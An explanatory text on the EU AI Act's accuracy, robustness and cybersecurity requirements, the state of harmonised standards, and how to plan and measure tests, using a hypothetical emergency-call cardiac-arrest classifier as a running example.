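According to Nolte, Rateike and Finck in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the European Commission accepted in 2021 that companies have to make their products work even without legal requirements, but wanted the requirements in law so that substandard operators would have to improve. The argument is a good one for the classifier, since a centre that never learns of missed arrests can't switch suppliers over them.

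### Article 15

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life cycle, but it sets no figure. Under Article 8, providers must consider the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A recall that would be far too low for a system that sends ambulances on its own might be appropriate for one that gives dispatchers a second opinion. Article 15 does not mention reliability. Its closest requirements are consistent performance and, in paragraph 4, resilience to faults.

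Paragraph 2 concerns the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. No provider can breach it.

Paragraph 3 requires the instructions for use to declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used to measure them. The provider chooses the metrics, and some make a system look better than others. For example, few emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, so a classifier that never flags a call is still right about most of them, and its provider could truthfully declare that figure. Annex IV makes it harder to rely on such a figure by also requiring the provider to explain in its technical documentation why the metrics suit the system.

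Paragraph 4 covers accidental problems. A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Examples are a change in the telephone network's compression method and a caller switching to loudspeaker. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures, so improving the model isn't enough if nobody checks the display after a software update.

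The same paragraph mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. Redundancy works when the parts fail independently. If two servers are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. But two copies of the same model will miss the same gasping patient, so adding the second copy does not improve recall. A dispatcher who still asks whether the patient is breathing is a useful backup, because the dispatcher can catch a cardiac arrest that the model misses.

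Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose the classifier retrains itself every month, and the centre looks up the hospital diagnosis only for flagged calls. The software labels all other calls "no arrest". Every arrest the classifier misses then enters the training data with that label, and the next version will probably miss more.

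Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback loops also occur in systems that have stopped learning. For example, if dispatchers wait for a flag before they ask about breathing, callers will describe the patient differently, and the model will receive calls unlike those in its training data. The duty on these loops doesn't cover this case, but the provider may still have to deal with it under paragraph 1 if accuracy suffers.

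Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address manipulated training data (data poisoning), manipulated pre-trained components (model poisoning), inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". Paragraph 5 therefore covers a caller who plays a crafted sound to trigger a false flag, while paragraph 4 covers motorway noise.

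### Which terms the Act defines

Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The
instructions, technical documentation and sales material all count as descriptions of that purpose. This makes it harder for a provider to excuse failures by claiming a narrow domain of use. For example, if the brochure recommends the classifier to dispatch centres along the Austrian border, the provider can hardly argue later that the system was not intended for Austrian callers.

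Article 3 of the Act defines testing data as data used for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before release. Validation data help developers tune the system, so the Act uses "validation" as engineers do rather than as ISO 9000 does.

Article 3 does not define accuracy, robustness, consistency or life cycle. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the technical standards for the Act, give "life cycle" its usual meaning in their draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026).

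The European Commission has explained what it means by accuracy only to those who write the standards. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. This definition is much broader than ISO's closeness to true values, and nearly the same as the Act's definition of performance. If the classifier's flags are correct but appear after the caller has hung up, they are accurate in ISO's sense but arguably inaccurate in the Commission's.

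### Testing and documentation

Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service, and earlier in development as appropriate. They must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. The tests should help them find the right measures against risks, and should ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's requirements.

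The Act doesn't explain what a probabilistic threshold is, but the natural reading is a limit on a rate, such as a minimum recall. Setting it before testing matters because a provider that first measures recall and then sets the threshold just below the result can't fail. An inspector would need dated records to detect this. Annex IV requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The draft risk management standard defines a test plan as a written document in the provider's risk management file, so an inspector could compare its date with those of the reports.

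That draft's examples of a test item include a requirements document and a user guide as well as software. A supplier that checks whether dispatchers can follow the classifier's instructions would therefore be testing in the draft's sense.

Article 13 requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect, along with known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them. For example, a provider that knows its system's recall falls beside motorways must tell the deployer. The provider must report performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

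Annex IV, which lists what the technical documentation for authorities must contain, is stricter on this point. Nolte and colleagues conclude from it that providers should measure accuracy at least twice, once overall and once for specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used. An authority may therefore see that the classifier finds fewer arrests among callers with a Turkish accent, while the centre has only an average. A centre that wants the group figures should ask for them in its contract.

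To produce such figures, the supplier may need data on callers' ethnic origin, which EU law protects as sensitive. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets providers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

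Bought-in components also cause difficulty, because the supplier has to document a system it may not fully understand. If it rents speech recognition from another company, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. Makers of free and open-source components are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. When the maker is exempt, the supplier may have to test for itself how the component performs on a bad phone line.

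### Who assesses conformity

Under Article 43, the providers of most Annex III systems, including the classifier, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outsider has to look at the test results before release. But providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where the Commission has issued them, common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such assessments.

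AI systems in Annex I products go through the assessment that the product law prescribes, which then includes the requirements of Article 15. This could well apply to the classifier, since software that informs treatment decisions may count as a medical device. If it does, the amended Article 43 gives priority to the medical device procedure, in which a notified body often takes part.

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer can do this only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the Act's requirements for such systems, including accuracy and robustness.

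The amending act may also exempt Annex I products from some requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product laws already protect people at least as well as the Act does, and how far this relieves providers of the duties in Articles 9 to 15. A medical device maker therefore can't yet know which parts of Article 15 will apply to it.

### General-purpose models

Article 55 concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, such as the largest language models. The Act presumes systemic risk when the training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

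Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, does not require accuracy or robustness to accidental problems. Nolte and colleagues observe that providers therefore do not have to make these models resilient to noisy data or to inputs that differ from the training data. They suspect that the gap results from the political negotiations, since the Commission's first draft did not address these models.

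There is a decent argument for leaving accuracy out of the rules for general-purpose models, because they have no single task and so nobody can say what share of real cases they should find. The argument is weaker for robustness, because a tester can check whether a model's answers change when the wording or background noise changes, whatever the task. If the supplier builds the classifier on a general-purpose model, the whole system still has to meet Article 15. The supplier may be unable to fix a weakness in someone else's model, and would then have to work around it with filters or a fallback.

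### When the duties apply

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The amending act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The EU attributed the postponement to delays in standards and guidance and in setting up national authorities. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

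The act gives no separate date for a system that belongs to both groups, as the classifier would if it were a medical device. The supplier of such a system would be wise to prepare for the earlier of the two groups' dates.

Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only after a significant change in design. The first unit of a given type and model determines whether this exemption applies, so a supplier that sells one classifier in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies without meeting Article 15. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, such as a classifier for a publicly run dispatch centre.

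The exemption gives suppliers a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when drift makes retraining desirable. It isn't clear whether retraining on new recordings would count as a significant change in design. If it does, a supplier that retrains its classifier has to meet the full requirements, which a competitor can avoid by letting its own classifier's performance decline.

The amending act moved machinery to a part of Annex I where Article 15 does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

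### How harmonised standards work

According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation of this kind has since 1985 contained only essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission reviews it. If the Commission finds that the standard reflects the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A system that complies with the standard is then presumed to conform with the legal requirements the standard covers.

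According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the system does not conform. Standards remain voluntary, so a supplier can comply with the Act without following them, but it then has to justify why its noise tests, for example, were sufficient.

A harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, and under the Commission's request the annex must also list relevant requirements that the standard leaves out. For example, a quality management standard can support a presumption that the supplier has a proper testing procedure, but not that the classifier finds enough arrests.

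A supplier gets no presumption of conformity with the Act from testing robustness by ISO's methods, however good the tests, because ISO standards don't qualify automatically. The Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO standards only where they are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. The Commission found that ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for AI management systems, has different goals from the Act, so it requested a new one.

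### The state of the standards

The Commission first asked for the standards in 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. In its replacement request of June 2025, it gave the new deadline as 31 August 2025, although a presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives it as August 2026. Both dates have passed. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures to speed up the work.

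Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists one of the main standards, EN 18286 on quality management, as published by July 2026. Several others have reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft.

Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind, and the committee has moved both topics out of Part 2 of the 18229 series, which now covers transparency. In 2025, *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, listed them together as Part 2. They were still together when a comment period ended on 6 January 2026, according to a page of the same title from ISS, DIN's Serbian counterpart. A DIN entry for the 2026 draft still has the old title above an abstract about transparency, so a reader searching for the accuracy standard can easily buy the wrong document.

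DIN now lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* confirms the part number for accuracy. The German projects for both parts began on 4 August 2026, and neither entry lists a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | At enquiry since May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | At enquiry since May 2026 |
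| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | At enquiry since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | Draft of 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project since August 2026, no draft listed |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | German project since August 2026, no draft listed |

The quality management standard went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, and was published within nine months. At the same pace, the accuracy and robustness parts would have to reach enquiry by about March 2027 to be published before 2 December 2027. The Commission would still have to review and cite them. Providers of Annex III systems will probably start without a presumption of conformity for either.

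For now, the Commission's request is the best guide to the accuracy standard. It calls for specifications under which providers select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also requests metrics for particular kinds of system where justified. For robustness, it specifies only that the standard should cover everything in Article 15(4).

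The existing drafts leave the hardest decisions to providers. The draft on risk management requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two providers could therefore follow it and accept different numbers of missed arrests.

The logging draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires systems to automatically record events throughout their life cycle, such as changes in their predictive accuracy. The classifier can log its scores, but to record a change in recall, someone has to link the logs to hospital diagnoses, including those for calls the classifier did not flag.

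### Unclear terms and the case for them

Nolte and colleagues object, among other things, that Article 15 separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers both, yet under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can serve as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. "Cybersecurity" therefore seems to have two meanings within the AI Act. Machine-learning researchers also call resistance to crafted inputs "adversarial robustness", while the Act treats it mostly as part of cybersecurity.

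The split matters in practice because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental problems but only "resilient" to attacks. The Act also mentions organisational measures only for accidental problems. Nolte and colleagues infer that the robustness duty is slightly stricter, perhaps because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. That justification is weak for the classifier, whose supplier controls neither the traffic nor the caller's telephone. When an odd sound on the line causes a false flag, the centre may never learn whether someone made the sound on purpose.

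The phrase "as resilient as possible" also seems at odds with the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1. Read literally, it would oblige the supplier to keep adding microphone types and dialects to its training data as long as each one helped a little. Nolte and colleagues treat the phrase as a more specific version of "appropriate" for robustness. They limit it by the state of the art, the need to balance it against other requirements, and Article 9, which accepts some residual risk. This reading is sensible, though it makes "possible" mean something close to "reasonable".

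"Consistently" is harder to interpret. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance of a metric over time could count as consistent performance, but note that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context. Variance also ignores the order of the results. If the classifier's monthly recall falls by one percentage point every month for a year, its variance is about 12. A classifier whose recall alternates between 3.5 points above and 3.5 points below a steady average has almost the same variance. The first classifier is getting worse and needs attention, while the second may be usable. A standard would therefore need a test for trends as well as a limit on variation. It would also need a minimum level of performance, because results can be consistent but poor.

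Another objection is that a robustness result depends on which accuracy metric is used. Motorway noise might halve the classifier's recall but barely change the share of cases it classifies correctly, because arrests are rare. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its system look most robust.

They also point out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most machine-learning research studies models. They conclude that providers should assess each component separately and derive the system's performance from the results. Separate tests help find faults, but they are not enough to establish how the whole system performs. A noise filter could pass its own test by removing background sounds, and a model that detects cardiac arrest could pass on unfiltered recordings. Together they might still miss arrests because the filter also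 removes the patient's gasps.

The argument for leaving the Act's terms open is that technical standards can change faster than legislation. The European Commission describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and performance-based, and requires them to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art. If the Act had fixed a minimum recall or a list of noise tests in 2024, lawmakers would have to amend it whenever speech recognition improved or a new kind of telephone line came into use. A single figure also could not suit both an emergency-call classifier and a system that ranks job applicants.

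Nolte and colleagues largely accept this division of labour. They ask for clearer standards and guidelines more than for a new law, although they caution that standards can also fall behind the technology. The division is easier to defend for metrics and thresholds, which depend on the technology and the task, than for the border between robustness and cybersecurity, which is a legal question that better technology won't answer. CEN and CENELEC couldn't settle that question on their own, because the Commission's request forbids them to define terms in ways that contradict the Act's intent.

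The defence also holds only if the standards exist. Until the parts on accuracy and robustness are published, the classifier's supplier chooses its own metrics and thresholds and assesses its own compliance. A dispatch centre that wants a particular recall on calls made beside a motorway will have to specify that in the purchase contract.

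## Turning the definitions into test requirements

The ISO definitions and the AI Act leave the choice of conditions, measures and thresholds to the test planner. The planner states the intended use, bounds the domain of use, lists the perturbations, ranks the risks, chooses measures, sets thresholds, and assigns each test to a stage of the life cycle. Following that order helps because a planner can't justify a recall threshold of 80%, for example, before deciding which calls it covers.

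### Intended use, domain of use and perturbations

A statement of intended use has to be specific enough to separate good results from bad ones. "Supports emergency dispatchers" is too vague. A better statement would be "The classifier analyzes emergency calls in German and flags likely cardiac arrests early enough for the dispatcher to explain chest compressions. The dispatcher decides what to do." Under that statement, a late flag is a failure, and using the classifier's scores to decide which caller to answer first is outside the intended use.

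The supplier can't write the statement alone. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing, a model's developers are unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know the context but lack the developers' technical insight. In the example, the dispatchers know when a flag comes too late to help, and the supplier knows how many seconds of speech the model needs.

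The domain of use comes next. In 24029-3, the draft standard on statistical robustness tests, ISO/IEC (2025) suggest describing a domain as a set of attributes with limits. For the classifier, these could be the caller's language, dialect and relation to the patient, the patient's age, the type of telephone and the background noise level.

The planner should also record the expected mix of calls. One of the draft's examples is a speech system designed for equal numbers of men and women but used by 80% male speakers. Its performance may change even though it was meant to handle every one of those voices. Suppose the classifier finds 90% of arrests when a man calls and 70% when a woman calls. Its recall is 80% if men and women make equal numbers of arrest calls, but 86% if men make four-fifths of them.

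Testers can list perturbations from the top down or from the bottom up. A top-down list starts from the domain and breaks it into parts. For a self-driving car, engineers divide the surroundings into weather, lighting and road conditions. For emergency calls, the parts might be the caller's surroundings, the caller's speech, the telephone and the network. A bottom-up list starts from problems in real data. Recordings of calls in which dispatchers missed a cardiac arrest might show that a television was often on in the room, a condition the planners hadn't thought of.

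ISO/IEC recommend the top-down approach at the start of a project and let developers adjust the list later, based on experience. They also call for a formal description, with a justification, of each type of challenge, how it varies and how intense it gets. For example, "traffic noise, from a steady hum to passing lorries, up to the loudness found in calls from the hard shoulder" is much closer to this than "noise", which would not be enough.

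### Ranking the risks

Ten perturbations, five kinds of caller and three kinds of telephone are already too many to test equally well, so the planner has to set priorities. The main guide is ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI testing published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series of software-testing standards to AI systems, and its core method is risk-based testing.

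Testers first identify what could go wrong. For each risk, they judge how severe the consequences would be and how likely it is, using evidence such as the quality of the requirements, the complexity of the system and past failures. They combine severity and likelihood into a level of exposure, rank the risks by exposure, and choose a treatment for each.

Multiplying severity by likelihood can give the same score to risks that the dispatch centre would not regard as equal. If a team scores both from 1 to 5, a trivial fault that is almost certain gets 1 × 5 = 5, and a rare fault that kills gets 5 × 1 = 5. The centre could rank every risk of a missed arrest above every risk of inconvenience, and use the scores only within each group.

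To find the right test for a risk, ISO/IEC suggest asking which part of the system it belongs to, such as the data, the model, the inputs or the outputs. For the classifier, the first few entries might look like this:

| Risk | Where it arises | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The training recordings include few infants | Data | Data quality testing |
| The model misses arrests when there is traffic noise | Model | Model testing |
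| The score is right but no flag reaches the screen | Link between components | Integration testing |
| Dispatchers can't act on the flag in time | Outputs and their use | Acceptance testing with dispatchers |
| The server fails during a shift | Operation | Recovery testing, and a plan for working without flags |

Ordinary software testing has four common levels: unit testing checks single pieces of code, integration testing checks their connections, system testing checks the complete system, and acceptance testing checks whether it is acceptable to users. TS 42119-2 adds data quality testing and model testing, typically between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing usually comes first because a model trained on bad data will probably need retraining, but testers can go back and forth between the two.

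Some of this testing is static, meaning that a reviewer examines an item without executing it. A reviewer who read the archive's records could find that all the arrest recordings came from the old telephone system with the hum, before anyone had trained a model on them. Reviewers should also check the labels. TS 42119-2 calls a label in the data the "ground truth", but adds in a note that it may not match the real world. If a doctor wrote "collapse" in the file of a patient in cardiac arrest, the label is wrong, and the test will count the classifier's correct flag as an error.

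ISO/IEC warn that treating one risk can create or worsen another. For example, the supplier could lower the cut-off so that the classifier misses fewer arrests, but the extra false flags might lead dispatchers to ignore it. Testing also can't treat every risk. A project without trained program designers needs to hire or train some, and for other risks the best treatment is a contingency plan, insurance or accepting the risk.

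ISO/IEC rightly count failure to meet stakeholders' requirements as a major risk, so testers need not choose between checking requirements and considering risks. But a risk list depends on what the people writing it know. If nobody on the team has ever taken an emergency call, the list will probably include many server failures but few of the ways frightened people describe a dying relative.

### Choosing measures, and what testing leaves out

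Some questions on the risk list have no obvious measure. NIST's outline uses "evaluation" as the general term for determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one of several evaluation methods, and it determines a measurable characteristic by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure, such as counting how many arrests the classifier flags in a fixed set of recordings. Interviewing dispatchers about why they ignored a flag is also evaluation, though not testing, and may explain more than the count does.

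Planners can often make a vague aim testable by narrowing it, but the narrower version may leave out part of what they meant. Suppose the aim is for flags to help dispatchers. A tester could measure the seconds between the flag and the first instruction to press on the patient's chest. Two testers would get the same figure, but it would not show whether a dispatcher was already giving instructions and found the flag distracting. NIST describes this as a trade-off, in which a narrower concept may make the measurement more reliable but less valid. The centre could measure the seconds and also interview some dispatchers.

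The outline also explains why large models are hard to test part by part. Engineers usually split a complex system into units, test each one and then test the connections. A large machine-learning model doesn't divide into units with separate jobs, so there may be no "agonal breathing" component to test separately. Its behaviour is also hard to predict, which makes its effects on the surrounding software hard to predict too. The training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. NIST concludes that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, and that evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings that hold only for a time.

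Under TS 42119-2, testers apply data quality testing and model testing to each model in a system. If the supplier rents its speech recognition from another company, it may never see the training recordings, so it can't test their quality. It can still run its own emergency calls through the speech recogniser, count the errors, and then test the whole classifier. This is a reasonable substitute, but it shows only how the recogniser handles the calls the supplier tried.

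NIST intended to develop the outline into a full draft and propose it to the ISO and IEC committee on AI through the American committee that takes part in it. It asked for comments on the outline by September 2025. The project's page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only the outline for testing, although the project's other topic, public documentation of models and datasets, had reached a full draft. Dunietz's slides on the project, *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, described NIST as working on concrete text. Even a finished draft would not specify which tests the dispatch centre should run, because NIST plans a general framework and considers the field too unsettled for detailed methods.

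### The TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a separate draft, AI 200-2, on how an organisation can build its own assessment. NIST calls the resulting assessment a TEVV-Athlon, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Its "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and is meant to suit anything from statistical models to AI agents. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.

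*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. In the first stage, the dispatch centre might set the objective that more patients get chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. In the second, it would decide what to measure, then build the tests, perhaps a replay of recorded calls and a simulated shift with real dispatchers. It would run the tests in the third stage. In the fourth, it would ask what the results support, and might conclude that the classifier is good enough for calls from homes but that there were too few calls from roads to tell whether it is good enough for those.

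Planning tests from objectives is similar to planning them from risks, because missing an objective counts as a risk in TS 42119-2. In practice, a planner who starts from risks may forget to test whether the classifier does any good, while one who starts from objectives may forget to test the server.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, values the last stage most, because organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk. A supplier might present a passing score on a public set of clear, acted calls, and the centre's managers might consider the matter settled. Marks would ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose those measures, what limited the results and what they did not test.

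### Why there is no general pass mark

None of these documents sets a figure that every AI system must reach. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 requires testers to base a threshold on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, existing knowledge and good practice, almost all of which differ between systems. Even for one system, the figure depends on the test, since 80% recall on calls from motorways is a much better result than 80% on calls from quiet kitchens. For some robustness measures, the draft recommends using the results only to compare models, not as an absolute verdict.

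Another reason is that people aim at pass marks. According to Marks, NIST's AI 200-2 draft cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. If every emergency-call classifier had to find 80% of the arrests in one public set of recordings, suppliers would tune their models to those recordings, and the results would become a poorer guide to performance on real calls.

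This flexibility puts buyers at a disadvantage. A supplier with a weak product can pick a low threshold and describe it as appropriate to the context, and a small dispatch centre may not have anyone who can challenge that choice. The reasons for flexibility count against a single threshold for all AI, but much less against a common threshold for one task. Dispatch centres in German-speaking countries have similar calls and similar needs. They could agree on a minimum recall and keep a shared set of test recordings secret from suppliers, which would also make it harder to tune a system to the test.

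### Ways to set a threshold

The centre can start by measuring how well its dispatchers perform now, without software. It can take a year of calls, look up which patients turned out to be in cardiac arrest, and count how many of those the dispatchers recognised. A classifier with a recall of 80% looks useful if the dispatchers recognised 70%, but needs some other justification if they recognised 85%.

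Comparing the classifier's recall with the dispatchers' can mislead, because it doesn't show how many arrests they would find together. Suppose that of 100 cardiac arrests the dispatchers recognise 70 and the classifier flags 80. If dispatchers act on the flags, the combined total could range from 80, if the classifier flags all 70 that the dispatchers recognise, to 100, if it flags all 30 that they miss. The centre should therefore also measure the classifier's recall on the arrests that its dispatchers missed. When a new classifier replaces an old one, the tester should run both on the same recordings, because one year's calls may be harder than another's.

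A baseline shows whether a system would be an improvement, but to decide how many false alarms that improvement is worth, the centre has to compare the consequences of missed arrests and false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and that lowering the cut-off would raise recall from 80% to 85% and the false alarm rate from 3% to 5%. The classifier would find 5 more arrests and wrongly flag 198 more of the 9,900 other calls, or about 40 more false alarms for each additional arrest found.

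Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. If the dispatcher spends 20 seconds asking about breathing, the centre spends about 13 minutes on questions for each arrest found, which most people would accept. If every flag sends an ambulance, crews make 40 unnecessary trips for each arrest found, and somebody else may have to wait. To make this comparison, the centre has to state what it would give up to find each arrest, though the calculation is rough because recognising an arrest does not guarantee that the patient survives, and dispatchers may stop responding after too many false flags.

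A sector rule, where one exists, has the advantage that the supplier did not choose it, but it may not fit the system. If a health authority required dispatch centres to recognise at least 75% of cardiac arrests, the figure would apply to dispatchers and software together, and a classifier with a recall of 60% could still help a centre to reach it. A rule written before the software existed might also be too lenient. A sector rule works best as a minimum, with the target set above it according to the baseline and the consequences of errors.

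### The requirements for the example

Suppose the dispatch centre and its supplier weigh all this and agree on three requirements before anyone runs the final test:

- Recall is at least 80%, and the lower end of a 95% interval has to show it.
- The false alarm rate is at most 3%.
- Background noise lowers recall by at most 5 percentage points, compared with the same calls without the noise.

A 95% interval is a range calculated from the results by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. If the classifier finds 80 of 100 arrests, its measured recall is 80%, but the interval runs from about 71% to 87%, so it fails. The rule requires the supplier to build a classifier that is clearly better than 80% and test it on enough arrests to show that. This seems fair, since the supplier, unlike the patients, can collect more recordings.

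The false alarm rate has no such condition because calls without an arrest are plentiful enough to keep the uncertainty small. With 9,900 such calls and a measured rate of 3%, the interval extends only about a third of a percentage point either way.

The limit on how far recall may fall under noise is in percentage points, not per cent. A fall from 84% to 79% is 5 points, but it means the classifier misses about 6% of the arrests it would otherwise have found. The requirements allow this fall even though it leaves recall under noise below 80%. A centre beside a motorway might want a separate minimum recall for noisy calls. The agreement also has to name the kinds of noise and their loudness, or the supplier could test only with faint noise.

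All three requirements have to hold at the same cut-off. Otherwise the supplier could report recall at a low cut-off, where the classifier flags nearly everything, and the false alarm rate at a high one, where it flags almost nothing.

### Thresholds chosen after the results

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to define thresholds beforehand, and few would openly fit one to a result they had already seen. More likely, the lower end of the interval falls short at 77%, and someone at the supplier then finds good reasons why the threshold should have been 75%. They might point out, for example, that dispatchers elsewhere recognise only 72% of arrests. The reasons may be true, but nobody would have looked for them if the result had been 81%, so the supplier reconsiders the threshold only when the classifier fails.

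Selective reporting has a similar effect, even if the threshold stays at 80%. A classifier whose true recall is exactly 80% has about a 2.5% chance that the lower end of its interval is above 80% by luck. Suppose the supplier tests it in ten districts, with a true recall of 80% in each, and reports only the best result. The chance that at least one district passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With twenty districts it is about 40%. Each calculation in the report would be correct, and the centre could not detect the problem without knowing about the other districts.

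Thresholds can still change for good reasons. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 requires new ones when developers discover new risks during design. If nobody set a threshold at the start, developers must set one during design, taking into account a baseline evaluation of performance. This is harmless if they measure the baseline on the dispatchers, an older system or validation data, but measuring it on the final test data would show them the result before they set the threshold.

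The simplest protection is for the centre to withhold the test recordings until both sides have signed the thresholds, the cut-off and the list of results to report. If the test then shows that a threshold was unreasonable, they can change it openly and test again on recordings that nobody has used.

### Assigning tests to the life cycle

The last step is to decide when each test takes place. ISO/IEC's draft takes seven stages from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary, and assigns robustness work to each. The table applies the same stages to the classifier.

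| Stage | Test work due | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify objectives, measures and perturbations; set and justify thresholds | The centre and supplier sign the three requirements |
| Design and development | Describe the data, prepare test data and scenarios, add thresholds for new risks | The supplier collects noisy calls and finds that loudspeakers cause trouble |
| Verification and validation | Compare results with the thresholds across the domain, for single and combined perturbations | Testers run the held-back calls, with and without noise |
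| Deployment | Check that new hardware or software has not changed the results | Testers repeat a set of calls on the centre's own server |
| Operation and monitoring | Repeat the assessment on current data, more often where risk is higher | The centre checks recent calls against hospital diagnoses |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier tests and record how the system and its domain have changed | The centre reviews the classifier after taking over a new district |
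| Retirement | Make a final assessment for the benefit of the next system | The centre passes its list of missed arrests to the new supplier |

Much of the work falls in the first two stages, before there is a finished model to test, partly because test data take time to collect and are easy to spoil. ISO/IEC want the test data to be independent of the training data in meaning, not just in separate files, as far as is reasonably practical. When two bystanders call about the same collapse, the recordings differ but describe the same patient in the same street. If one recording is used for training and the other for testing, the classifier may do well on the second because it was trained on the same incident. The supplier should therefore divide the recordings by incident, not by call.

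A model can change at deployment, which is easy to overlook because it is supposed to be the same one that passed. Engineers often adapt a model to cheaper or faster hardware by storing its values with fewer digits. This shifts the scores slightly, so a call that was just above the cut-off can end up just below it. The supplier can check for this without new labels by running the same recordings on the original and new hardware and examining every call whose flag has changed.

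## Measuring accuracy

Suppose the testers run the classifier on 10,000 recorded calls that the centre has held back. According to the doctors' records, 200 of these calls were about a cardiac arrest. The classifier flags 170 of the 200, and it also flags 196 of the other 9,800. A confusion matrix sorts the calls by what was true and what the classifier did:

| | Arrest | No arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
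| Flag | 170 | 196 | 366 |
| No flag | 30 | 9,604 | 9,634 |
| All calls | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

### Share correct, recall and precision

The classifier is right about 9,774 of the 10,000 calls (170 + 9,604), or 97.74%. A system that never flags a call would be right about all 9,800 calls without an arrest, or 98%. By this measure, the centre would do slightly better without the classifier, even though the classifier identifies 170 cardiac arrests.

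Recall is 170/200, or 85%, and the false alarm rate is 196/9,800, or 2%. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 170/366, or 46%. The classifier flags few of the calls that are not arrests, but there are 49 of those calls for every arrest, so more than half of its flags are false.

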